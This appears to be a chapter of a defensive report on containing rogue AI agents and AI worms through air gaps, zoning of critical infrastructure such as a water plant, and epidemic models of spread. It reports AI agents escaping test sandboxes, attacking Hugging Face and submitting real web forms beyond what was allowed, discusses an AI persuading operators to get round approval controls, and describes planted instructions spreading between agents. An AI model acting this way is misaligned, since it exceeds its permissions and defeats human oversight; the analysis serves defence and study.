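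| What crosses | Size | Link at 1 Mbit/s | USB drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text files that define an OpenClaw agent | 50 KB | 0.4 seconds | Almost instant |
| Small model | 8 GB | 18 hours | 3 minutes |
| Largest model in the Palisade tests | 119 GB | 11 days | 40 minutes |
| Very large model | 1 TB | 93 days | 5.6 hours |

The USB times cover copying in one direction, so loading and then unloading the drive takes twice as long. A person could still take the small model across a gap during a coffee break. The text files are easy to move by either route, but they are useless behind a gap unless a model is already running there. Organisations that install AI models on their isolated networks, as some militaries do, save an intruder from having to bring one.

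The transfer time over a slow link matters mainly relative to how quickly defenders react. Mandiant puts the median time to detect an intrusion at 10 days. In that time, a 1 Mbit/s link can carry 108 gigabytes, which is 13 copies of the small model but only about a tenth of the very large one. A speed limit is therefore better at preventing a large model from leaving the network than at preventing a small one from entering it.

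A limit on outgoing bandwidth is attractive to AI developers, who have to stop anyone, including the model itself, from copying the weights. Text needs little bandwidth, so the limit wouldn't affect a small service much. At about 32 bits per token, a 1 Mbit/s link could deliver 50 tokens a second to about 600 users at once. A service with a million simultaneous users would need 1.6 billion bits a second, enough to copy out a 1-terabyte model in about 83 minutes. Popular services therefore need other protection, such as a gateway that lets out only text and counts how much each user receives.

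### Isolating the AI itself

An air gap can also isolate the AI itself. James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali have proposed Guillotine, a hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines and controls their access to the hardware) for powerful models that might go rogue. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute that Mickens directs, compares Guillotine's air gap, hardware controls and fail-safes to the containment structures of nuclear power plants.

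Most AI developers have relied on software sandboxes, which are more convenient than air gaps. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to confine to a test, attacked Hugging Face over six days in July 2026. OpenAI said afterwards that it was isolating its sandboxes more strictly and tightening internet access.

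In Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told during tests that it had no internet access, but it did, and the company didn't realise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three the company disclosed in July. That case took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search missed some of the records. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

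An operator therefore has to keep testing whether an air gap exists, since a network diagram shows only the intended design. The developer can also watch for signs of a connection. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now runs a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a sensible second line of defence, but it is less reliable than physical disconnection because the classifier can make mistakes.

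In other tests, developers gave models internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time of its incident but no longer is. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) that Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

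The suspension protects outsiders but makes the tests less informative. Testers can give a model copies of websites to use, but a copy won't contain every form, fee and broken page found on the real internet. Anthropic learned that Claude would submit real forms from tests in which it had access to them. If testing moves entirely offline, some of these problems will probably appear for the first time after release, when many more people are using the model.

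After release, complete isolation is rarely an option. Isolating a personal agent such as Muse or Dots, for example, would remove most of what its users pay for. An air gap might be worth the trouble for weapons research or for a model that its developer doesn't yet trust. People would carry questions in and answers out. The model could then affect the outside world mainly through the people who read its answers, though it might still mislead them.

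## Dividing critical infrastructure into zones

Most vital services can't run behind an air gap. Some of a water utility's computers have to exchange data so that it can send bills, order chemicals and let an engineer deal with a failed pump at night. Utilities therefore usually rely on segmentation.

### One water plant

A hypothetical water utility supplies a city of 200,000 people. Its office network handles email, billing and staff records, and connects to the internet. Its control room has screens where operators monitor the plant, a server that stores readings, and computers that engineers use to reprogram equipment. Controllers in the plant, which are small, rugged computers, read sensors, switch pumps on and off and adjust the chlorine dose. A separate safety system shuts off the chlorine supply if a detector senses leaking gas.

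A buffer zone sits between the office and the control room, and no connection passes straight through it. The control room sends a copy of its readings to a server in the buffer zone, where office staff can look at them. An engineer working from home logs in to another computer in the buffer zone, called a jump host, and from there opens a session to the control room. The utility can record that session or cut it off.

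| Boundary | Traffic allowed | What an intruder in the office could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Internet to office | Email, web browsing, staff logins | Bills, customer records, plant drawings, staff passwords |
| Office to buffer zone | Requests for copied readings, engineers' logins | The copied readings, and the jump host if the intruder has an engineer's login |
| Buffer zone to control room | Readings out; engineers' sessions and checked updates in | Operators' screens, but only through the jump host or a bad update |
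| Control room to controllers | Measurements out; commands and settings in | Pumps and chlorine dose, but only after taking over a control-room computer |
| Controllers to safety system | Status readings out; no commands in | Nothing, if engineers reprogram the safety system only on site |

An intruder in the office network could do a lot of harm without crossing any of the inner boundaries, for example by encrypting the billing system. The intruder might still reach the controllers, but only through a few machines that the utility can monitor. The boundary above the controllers matters most because many older controllers execute any command they receive.

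The safety system is separate because it has to work when everything else has failed. In 2017 malware called Trisis reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down and nobody was hurt, but if an attacker disables a safety system, an ordinary fault can cause an explosion.

Layers like these can help in two ways, which *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026) calls blockade and delay. In a blockade, the defender builds so many barriers that no attacker gets through all of them, even if each barrier is weak. In a delay strategy, each barrier only has to slow attackers enough for the defender to find and remove them in time, so delay is useless if nobody is looking for them.

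### Deciding which machines may exchange traffic

Engineers number the levels of such a plant using the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s to organise factory computing. Sensors and pumps are at level 0, controllers at level 1, operators' screens at level 2, site-wide servers at level 3, and office systems at levels 4 and 5. Traffic should pass only between neighbouring levels. Modern equipment doesn't always fit the model. For example, a pump sensor that reports to its manufacturer's cloud service connects level 0 directly to the internet.

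The international standard IEC 62443 divides a plant by risk. A zone is a group of machines that need the same protection, and a conduit is a permitted path between zones. The utility could put the chlorine controllers in a stricter zone than the ventilation controllers, although both are at level 1. The utility then gives each zone a target on a four-step scale, which runs from protection against accidental misuse to protection against skilled attackers with large resources. The scale helps the utility spend money where it matters, but planners tend to assume that these skilled attackers are rare. If AI makes their skills common, many targets will be too low.

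A zero trust system checks who is making each request, from which device and for what purpose, even when the machine or user is already inside the network. Microsegmentation applies the same idea to the network by putting each machine or small group of machines in its own zone. One of the utility's pump controllers could then contact the control room but not the other pumps. This would have hampered the worm in the Guan study, whose copies searched the whole network for new targets.

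Offices can adopt zero trust more easily than plants can. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes applying office methods wholesale to plants as neither reasonable nor feasible. Control equipment often runs continuously for decades, so there are few chances to update it. Many older devices use insecure protocols, and scanning these devices can interrupt the processes they control. They also keep few logs, which makes an intruder harder to find. A utility can put a modern firewall in front of such a device, but the device may never be able to check who sent a command.

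### Who has to build the walls

Whether an operator must segment its network depends on its industry and country.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it says about separation | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP standards | Owners and operators of the North American high-voltage grid | Important control systems need a defined perimeter, and outside connections must pass through controlled access points | Binding; American fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day |
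| NIS2 directive | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors in the EU | Operators must take proportionate measures against cyber risks; the preamble lists segmentation as basic practice | Binding through national laws |
| TSA pipeline directives | Operators of pipelines that the US Transportation Security Administration considers critical | Control systems must be able to keep running safely if the office network is compromised | Binding |
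| NIST SP 800-82 | Anyone with operational technology | Detailed advice on zones, buffer zones and firewalls | Voluntary for private companies |
| IEC 62443 | Operators and equipment makers worldwide | Zones, conduits and target levels | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

The grid standards are the most specific, but their requirements depend on how much a site matters to the grid. Small wind and solar farms mostly fall into the lowest class or outside the standards. In June 2025 the American energy regulator approved another standard that requires the more important sites to monitor inside their perimeter, not only at its edge.

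American water utilities face much weaker federal requirements. A 2018 law obliges those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, but not to segment their networks. The utility in the example could legally run its billing system and chlorine controls on one network.

CISA and its partners have filled some of the gaps with advice. According to WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), the July 2026 isolation guide advises operators to identify vital systems and critical customers, and to sort their networks by criticality and trust. Without this sorting, an operator wouldn't know which connections to cut in a crisis. Crowell & Moring point out that CISA's wider programme also asks operators to plan for intruders who may already be inside the control network.

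That assumption makes barriers inside the network more important. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, objects that attackers often enter through trusted connections well before anyone declares a crisis, and that isolating the network is then not enough without controls inside it. Xage sells such controls, but the attacks on Poland support his argument.

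### Maersk and Colonial Pipeline

The NotPetya worm of June 2017 shows how far malware can spread through a network with too few internal barriers. It entered the shipping company Maersk through its Ukrainian business and spread through the company's networks around the world. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. Work stopped at 17 of its 76 port terminals. The computers on its ships were not infected, but the ships were of limited use while the ports couldn't identify containers.

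Rebuilding depended on the domain controllers, servers that store every user's account and permissions. Maersk had about 150 of them, and each copied its data to the others. This protected the company if one server failed, but the worm wiped nearly all of them together. The only one left intact was in Ghana, because a power cut had knocked the office offline before the worm arrived. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so staff carried it by hand to Britain via Nigeria.

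In May 2021 criminals encrypted some of Colonial Pipeline's office systems. Nobody found evidence that they had reached the computers that ran the pipeline, but the company shut it anyway, mainly because it couldn't be sure the attack wouldn't spread. According to press reports, it was also worried about billing. The pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast and stayed shut for about five days. Thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, of which the authorities later recovered roughly half.

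The separation at Colonial may have worked technically and still failed to keep the fuel moving. Operators need to know within hours that an attack on the office systems has stopped at the boundary, and to be able to run the plant without those systems. The TSA issued its directives in response to this case, which is why it asks for control systems that can keep running on their own.

### The attacks on Poland

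The most informative recent test came on 29 December 2025, when attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at energy sites across Poland during cold, snowy weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Its later *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* adds a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents.

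CERT Polska linked the attackers to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The security companies ESET and Dragos at first attributed the attack to a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). Britain and the EU formally blamed Centre 16 in July 2026, as SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026) reports.

Many of the wind and solar farms had divided their networks into separate parts, but at each site one device served as both the firewall and the entry point for remote staff. Once the attackers controlled that device, they could reach every part of the network. They damaged the controllers that let the grid companies monitor and command the sites. The turbines and panels kept generating power, though CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to create a risk of interruption. Even the loss of all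 30 sites wouldn't have destabilised the Polish grid.

A simpler barrier, the serial link, probably helped protect the grid companies. They typically require each farm to connect to them over this old type of connection, which carries a narrow set of control messages instead of general network traffic. CERT Polska considers a direct attack on a grid company from a captured farm less likely over such a link.

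Segmentation had little to do with the outcome at the large heat plant. The first signs of an intruder dated from March 2025, and the attacker eventually gained accounts with access across the organisation. Security software on the individual machines then stopped the destructive program on more than 100 computers where it had already started, and the plant kept supplying heat.

The smaller plant came closest to serious harm. The attackers got in from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid company ran for its equipment. That network should have connected each site only with the grid company, but its configuration let any device contact any other. Two attempts to log in to the plant's own firewall failed, but this didn't stop the attackers because they were already behind it. They stopped a steam turbine and the equipment that treats the plant's process water. Operators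 restarted both quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

The attackers had been in the smaller plant's network for 11 days, about as long as Mandiant's median time for detecting an intrusion. So the layers did delay them, but nobody used the time. The plant at first blamed the stoppage on a contractor working there. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the other attacks. The staff began repairs while the attackers were still in the network.

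None of this required an AI agent, although CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote part of one of the destructive programs. That part overwrote only some of each file to save time, but it was slower than overwriting the whole file. The attackers' automation was also crude. At the wind farms, it went through the devices in numerical order, and when it failed on one, it did not try the rest of that part of the network. An agent would presumably have kept going, as copies of the worm in the Guan study did when they retried machines that others had failed to take. Some of the Polish equipment may have survived because the attackers' tools were less persistent.

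### How often the separation is real

Operators often believe their networks are more separate than they are. In 2011 Sean McGurk, then director of the American government's cyber-security operations centre, told Congress that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, assessors had never found a control network that was separate from the office network. They found 11 direct connections on average, and as many as 250.

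The perimeters around control networks have probably improved since. Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, reported weak perimeters in 77% of its customer engagements in 2021 and 50% in 2022. Its customers may be better or worse protected than the average company, and the mix of customers changes from year to year. Even 50% would be high for such an important barrier.

The Polish investigators asked several organisations that use private mobile networks how they had configured them, and commonly found the same fault that had exposed the heat plant. Most of these organisations had presumably drawn the connection as a private line on their network diagrams. CERT Polska believes similar configurations are widespread abroad too. It recommends that a plant trust such a network no more than the internet if the plant can't inspect it.

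These findings all concern mistakes rather than clever attacks, which is somewhat encouraging because operators can fix mistakes. An AI agent could help operators find these mistakes by comparing the network diagram with the actual traffic every night, but it could also make the same comparison for an intruder.

### Limits that intelligence can't remove

A sufficiently capable AI might defeat patching and monitoring, because both depend on defenders being more skilled than attackers. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, thinks AI is close to that point, citing Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. Steffenson recommends keeping these defences but also designing systems so that the worst failures cannot be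 caused digitally.

For the water utility, this could mean buying a smaller chlorine pump. If the pump can't deliver a dangerous dose even at full speed, no command can make it do so, whoever sends it. A mechanical valve that opens when the pressure gets too high works the same way. The utility stays connected and an attack can still cause trouble, but there is a limit to how bad it can get.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater extend this reasoning to superintelligence in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, an essay summarising their 2025 report for RAND. They observe that even a superintelligent attacker would be subject to physics, information theory and the limits of computation. Security engineers could use such limits as primitives, or basic building blocks. Protocols combine the primitives, practices keep the result usable for people, and a threat model specifies what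 the attacker can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present this as a hypothesis and don't claim that perfect defence is possible.

In their example, two people exchange messages while an AI tries to read them. As the AI becomes more capable, the defenders take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

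The one-time pad is an example of a limit that intelligence can't remove. Suppose the control room sends a valve the command OPEN and shifts each letter forward in the alphabet by a secret random amount, here 3, 20, 9 and 2, to produce RJNP. The command SHUT, with shifts of 25, 2, 19 and 22, also produces RJNP. Every other four-letter word produces it too with some set of shifts, and all sets are equally likely. An eavesdropper who intercepts the message therefore learns only its length, however long they analyze it. This holds only if the shifts are truly random, each letter has its own shift, and the shifts are never reused.

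The proof covers only the message in transit. An intruder who controls the computer in the control room can read the command before it is encrypted, or send a different one. Real systems contain many such computers.

An AI could also get around the mathematics by persuading someone to help it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion can fail and might expose the AI, and that a plant can require several people to approve a dangerous action. If an AI needed two operators and had a 20% chance of persuading each, it would have a 4% chance of persuading both, assuming the chances are independent. But a convincing fake emergency might well fool both.

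Gruetzemacher (2026) builds on this work in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which divides incidents in which AI escapes human control into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. The hope is that hardening moves some incidents from the second group to the first. The proposed measures include hardware that requires cryptographic approval before autonomous machines can act, and physical controls, which only people can operate, for shutting down energy systems.

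The argument seems strongest for a few functions where the danger is physical and simple, such as too much chlorine or too much pressure. It is weaker for a payment system or a hospital's records, where the harm lies in the data and a physical device such as a valve can't limit it. Time is also a problem, because a country has thousands of plants with equipment that lasts for decades, and AI has been improving much faster than utilities replace it. The owners have little incentive to hurry, since connecting everything is cheap and, as Steffenson observes, resilience is almost impossible to measure until it is needed.

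Suppliers make it harder to keep zones separate. A small utility often has nobody who can repair its controllers, so it gives the manufacturer remote access and installs the manufacturer's updates. CISA lists both among the routes that attackers have used into control networks. Requiring suppliers to connect through the jump host, in a session that staff open for each job and close afterwards, would remove most of the standing access. However, someone would have to be on call to open a session whenever a pump fails at night.

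### Agents inside the zones

Operators have also begun to use AI inside protected zones. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published in December, sorts uses of AI by Purdue level. At levels 0 to 3, operators typically use small predictive models, for example to detect wear in a pump. They typically use language models and agents at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

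That division may not last, because some control devices already come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and the agencies expect more devices whose AI can change how the equipment runs. They advise buyers to ask whether the product can work without the supplier's cloud and whether the operator can switch the AI off. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

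Where an agent runs matters more than how capable it is. Suppose a water utility uses an agent to look for leaks. If the agent works in the office on copied readings, an instruction hidden in an email can make it give bad advice, which someone may act on. If the same agent runs in the control room, reads suppliers' manuals online and can change pump settings, it creates a path from the internet to the controllers. A firewall might not block this path, because the utility has approved every connection the agent makes. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, likewise warns that agents with tools blur the boundaries between the model, its data and the system it acts on.

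CISA and its partners therefore prefer that the plant push data out and that the AI have no standing access back in. Where an AI does influence equipment, they want a person to approve its actions. This is sensible, but an operator who approves 200 good suggestions in a week will probably look less carefully at the next one, and the agencies warn that false alarms tire operators out.

They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill of running the plant by hand. The July 2026 isolation guide depends on that skill. A utility that used AI to employ fewer experienced operators might be able to disconnect its plant but not run it afterwards.

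An agent can cause an accident in critical infrastructure without going rogue. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because small failures combine faster than anyone can understand them. Jackson expects agents to make systems more complex and more tightly coupled. He cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, in which almost a quarter used agents at least moderately but only one in five had mature rules for governing them. The survey covered businesses in general, and control room operators are usually more cautious.

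The utility could let an agent suggest a chlorine dose and have the controller reject any value outside a narrow safe range. This would keep much of the benefit with less of the risk. A faulty or hostile agent could still waste chemicals or treat the water somewhat badly, but routine tests would probably reveal it. The range has to be stored where the agent can't change it, so the agent must not be able to reprogram the controllers as an engineer can. Devices whose AI can modify the control logic would give that AI nearly the same access.

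## How much a boundary slows or stops spread

Most real boundaries leak, as the private mobile network in Poland did. The protection a leaky boundary gives depends mainly on how fast the outbreak grows on the other side. Epidemiologists worked out most of the mathematics for diseases, and computer scientists have applied it to computer viruses since 1991. In this section, an infected machine is one that runs a copy of a rogue agent, and an infected agent is one that has picked up a planted instruction and passes it on.

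### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections caused by one infection. If R is 2, one infected machine leads to 2 more, then 4, then 8, and the tenth round adds about 1,000. If R is 0.5, an outbreak of 1,000 machines adds 500, then 250, and dies out after about 1,000 more infections. When R is below 1, a single infection leads on average to 1/(1 − R) infections in total, counting itself. That total is 2 if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99, so small changes in R matter a lot just below 1.

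The speed of an outbreak depends on both R and how long each round takes. If R is 2 and a round takes five days, the number of new infections doubles every five days, a growth rate r of about 0.14 a day.

In the simplest models of spread, R is the number of others that each infected agent reaches, multiplied by the chance of infecting each one. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) applies this to AI agents that trade on financial markets. A tenfold drop in the chance of infection does not lower R if each message reaches ten times as many agents. On a forum where every agent reads every post, an outbreak could start even with the most resistant model in the paper's calculations once there were more than ten agents.

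The longer agents stay infected, the more contacts a partition must block. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects how a planted instruction would spread if each agent exchanged messages with five others. With the model most likely to comply, 84% of attempts succeed, so each infected agent causes 4.2 new infections per round at first. If agents stayed infected for only one round, a partition that blocked just over three-quarters of contacts would bring R below 1. But the paper's main projection assumes that operators clean up only 5% of infected agents per round. Agents then stay infected for about 20 rounds, and the partition would have to block almost 99% of contacts.

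Averages like these hide a lot of variation. In the 12 simulated outbreaks in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 318 agents became infected through content they shared with one another. Of these, 53% infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. One agent directly infected 19 others. Most leaks through a boundary would therefore probably cause no further infections, and an operator who had seen several harmless leaks could easily underestimate the next one.

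### Two zones and a leak

Suppose a worm is spreading on the internet, and a company network connects to the internet through one guarded link. The number of infected machines outside starts at I0 and grows exponentially at a rate r per day, reaching I0·e^(rt) after t days. Each infected machine has a small chance ε per day of getting a copy of the worm across the link.

The expected number of crossings by day t is ε multiplied by the total number of days that machines outside have spent infected:

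(ε·I0/r)·(e^(rt) − 1)

If the crossings are independent, the chance that none has happened yet is e raised to minus that number. Setting this chance to one half gives the median time to the first crossing:

t = (1/r)·ln(1 + r·ln 2/(ε·I0))

In *Global disease spread*, Gautreau, Barrat and Barthélemy (2008) derived a formula closely related to this one for a disease that air passengers carry between cities. Their formula gives the mean instead of the median, and it also depends on the logarithm of the leak.

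With r = 0.14 a day, I0 = 10 and ε = 0.0001 a day, the median time to a crossing is about 33 days. The chance of a crossing is one in ten within 20 days and nine in ten within 41. If the company makes the wall ten times tighter, so that ε is 0.00001 a day, the median rises to only 49 days. Making it a thousand times tighter than the original raises the median to about 82 days.

The gain is small because the outbreak keeps growing while the wall holds. After another 16 days there are ten times as many infected machines outside, which cancels out the tenfold improvement. The formula would give very different results if the number of infected machines grew more slowly:

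| Infected machines outside, starting from 10 | Median time to first crossing | With a wall ten times tighter |
|---|---|---|
| Double every five days | 33 days | 49 days |
| Increase by 3.3 a day | 62 days | 202 days |
| Stay at 10 | 693 days | 19 years |

A tighter boundary therefore delays a growing outbreak but doesn't keep it out permanently. The delay can still be decisive if somebody ends the outbreak in the meantime. If defenders cleaned up all the infected machines outside on day 30, the worm would have had a 37% chance of crossing the original boundary by then, and less than a 5% chance of crossing the tighter one.

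Slowing the outbreak outside the boundary can help more than improving the boundary itself. Halving the growth rate in the example would raise the median from 33 to 56 days. No single company can do this, but many together might. In one scheme, every machine limits how often it contacts machines it has not contacted before. Moore, Shannon and colleagues say in *Internet Quarantine* that universal adoption could slow a worm by up to ten times, although its growth would still be exponential.

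A second wall can also help more than a tighter first one. Gautreau and colleagues found that an epidemic's arrival time along a chain of similar cities increases roughly in proportion to the number of cities. If the worm had to start again from a single machine in a buffer zone and grew there at the same rate, a second wall as leaky as the first would delay it by up to another 49 days. The actual delay would be somewhat shorter because more copies would keep arriving from outside. It would be much shorter if both walls had the same weakness, because an agent that got through one could get through the other the same way.

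### Many small zones

When a network has many zones, the worm may never reach most of them. If an outbreak infects an average of n machines in one zone, and each of those machines causes an average of c infections in other zones, then one infected zone infects c·n others on average. Spread between zones dies out if c·n is below 1.

Epidemiologists use the same rule for households. According to *The impact of household structure on disease-induced herd immunity*, a large outbreak is possible only if a typical infected household causes more than one infection outside it. The disease may infect everyone in a few homes without spreading further.

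The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* copied itself to an average of 20.4 of 33 machines. If a company consisted of many such zones, containing the worm would require c, the average number of infections each infected machine causes in other zones, to stay below 1/20.4, or 0.049. At that limit, 20 infected machines together would cause about one infection elsewhere. With zones of five machines and the same infected share, n, the average number of infected machines per zone, would be about 3.1, and c could be as high as 0.32.

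Smaller zones can therefore have leakier walls, but they also make more links cross a wall. Suppose each machine in the 33-machine zones needs to exchange data with ten others in its zone and one outside. In a zone of five, it can have at most four partners inside, so at least seven of its links cross a wall. If every link is as risky as before, c rises at least sevenfold while the limit on c rises only 6.6-fold, so the company gains nothing from the smaller zones.

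Smaller zones help the company only if it removes some of those links or controls them better than before. An operator can estimate whether it has done so. *How segmented is my network?* (2026) reviews several measures of segmentation, including one based on how easily an attacker can move through a network in a given number of steps. Some of the studies it covers found that firewalls between zones measurably reduced such movement.

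Isolating one part of a network can backfire. *Epidemiological Dynamics in Populations Structured by Neighbourhoods and Households* models two neighbourhoods, one with larger households. If people have the same number of contacts but keep more of them within their own neighbourhood, each infected household causes more infections on average, because more of the contacts lead to large households. A worm might likewise spread more if it had plenty of time and a boundary confined it to the part of a company's network with the largest zones. The operator should therefore divide those zones first.

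*Bending the Curve* (2026), which applies epidemic terms to ransomware, describes a digital equivalent of herd immunity. Hardening or segmenting enough systems to interrupt the spread also protects old systems that nobody can patch. In the simplest model, the necessary share is 1 − 1/R, or 75% if R is 4. This could help plants with decades-old equipment. However, a machine that is immune to a worm's only exploit may not be immune to an agent that can look for another weakness.

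### Hubs

These calculations treat all zones as equally connected. In most networks a few points have far more connections than the rest. At Maersk, for example, the servers that stored user accounts had connections throughout the company.

Colizza and Vespignani (2008), in *Invasion threshold in heterogeneous metapopulation networks*, calculated how much this matters when people carry a disease between cities. Their threshold for spread between cities contains the factor

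(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩²

where k is the number of links a city has and the angle brackets mean the average over all cities. Take a company with 100 zones and an average of four links per zone. If every zone has exactly four, the factor is 0.75. If 95 zones have two links and five have 42, the average is still four but the factor is 5.5. In a randomly wired network, the uneven company would have to make its walls about seven times tighter to get the same protection.

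Colizza and Vespignani conclude that cutting travel tenfold would not be enough to stop a disease from spreading through modern transport networks. But in their model, a single infected arrival in a new city fails to start an outbreak with probability 1/R, even when R is above 1. If R is 2, half of such arrivals start no outbreak.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani reached a more pessimistic result in an earlier paper, *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*. They studied networks in which the number of links per node varies so widely that a few hubs have an enormous number. They found no epidemic threshold, so in a large enough network even a virus that spreads very poorly can survive indefinitely. It keeps reaching the hubs, which pass it to many other nodes before being cleaned.

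But a virus can survive without spreading widely. Their formula for the share of machines infected at any time is approximately 2·e^(−1/(mλ)), where λ is the infection rate divided by the cure rate and 2m is the average number of links per machine. With an average of six links and λ = 0.05, about 0.25% of machines are infected. The same virus would die out in an evenly connected network with six links per machine.

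This fits the record of older computer viruses fairly well. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed 814 viruses reported between 1996 and 2000. Most vanished within two months, but the families that survived had typical lifetimes of about 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software could usually deal with a new virus within days or weeks. A rogue agent might similarly persist for a long time on a small share of neglected machines.

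Real networks may be less vulnerable than the randomly wired ones in the model. *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* (Eguíluz and Klemm) reports that a threshold can return when neighbours tend to share neighbours, as they do on the internet. A worm then wastes many attempts on machines that other copies have already reached.

Hubs are also good places for defences. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) describes a model in which protecting 20% of the hubs was enough to prevent infection. *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks* (2026) similarly lists segmenting highly connected machines as a control that can disrupt malware. A company would therefore start with its login servers, backup systems and update servers. A network diagram won't show all the hubs, because shared passwords, suppliers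 and trust between systems are also links, according to *Bending the Curve*.

### Code Red and Slammer

On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. It tried internet addresses at random, looking for a known flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes. Most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw.

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore and colleagues used simulations to study what it would have taken to contain such a worm. They modelled 360,000 vulnerable machines and a worm that tried ten addresses a second. One defence blocked all traffic from machines known to be infected. Another blocked any traffic that contained the worm's code. They counted a defence as effective if it kept infections below 1% of vulnerable machines for 24 hours in at least 95% of simulations.

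Blocking infected machines contained the worm only if the whole internet reacted to each new infection within 20 minutes. The worm searched the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in the internet's older addressing system and found a vulnerable machine about once in 12,000 attempts, or every 20 minutes at ten attempts a second. If the defence blocked each machine sooner than that, the machine caused fewer than one new infection on average (a reproduction number below one).

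Filtering by content gave defenders up to two hours to respond, because one description of the worm's code was enough to block every copy. An agent that writes a different attack for each machine might remove that advantage. *Internet Quarantine* says that if every copy looked different, filtering by content would work no better than blocking infected machines one at a time.

Defenders had much less time to contain faster worms. To keep infections below 10% of machines when a worm tried 100 addresses a second, they had to block infected machines within 3 minutes or recognise the worm's code within 18 minutes. When a worm tried 1,000 addresses a second, even the deadline for recognising its code fell to about two minutes.

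The results above assume that every network takes part. When only three-quarters of customer networks filtered traffic, with a two-hour reaction time, the simulated Code Red worm reached over a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. When the 40 largest internet providers filtered instead, it reached less than 5%, because most traffic passes through those providers.

Even filtering by the 100 largest internet providers couldn't contain a worm that tried 100 addresses a second. The worm could still reach 18% of machines, however fast the providers reacted. The providers covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines. Without filtering, each copy of the worm would have found about 720 vulnerable machines a day, so it could still find about 8 a day through the uncovered 1.1% of paths. At Code Red's slower speed, each copy would have found only 0.8 a day through the same gap. A boundary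 that stops 99% of attempts can therefore contain a slow worm for a day but fail to contain a faster one.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread faster than people could respond. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks, stopped cash machines and led to cancelled flights.

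Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour. The worm was unusually easy to filter because it used a channel that few essential services needed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the filters saved bandwidth but did not limit the spread, since almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

The crossing-time formula shows how little a better wall would have bought in these cases. A tenfold improvement buys a little over three doublings.

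| Outbreak | Doubling time | Extra delay from a wall ten times tighter |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 2 hours |
| Example with r = 0.14 a day | 5 days | 16 days |

AI worms have so far spread much more slowly than Slammer. The worm in the Guan study took about five days to reach half of its small network, because it had to call its language model hundreds of times for each target. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of agents on home devices to take days to double. A boundary that would have been useless against Slammer could give defenders enough time to respond to an agent of this kind, at least until models get faster. The boundary would have to be in place before the outbreak, and someone would have to notice the outbreak.

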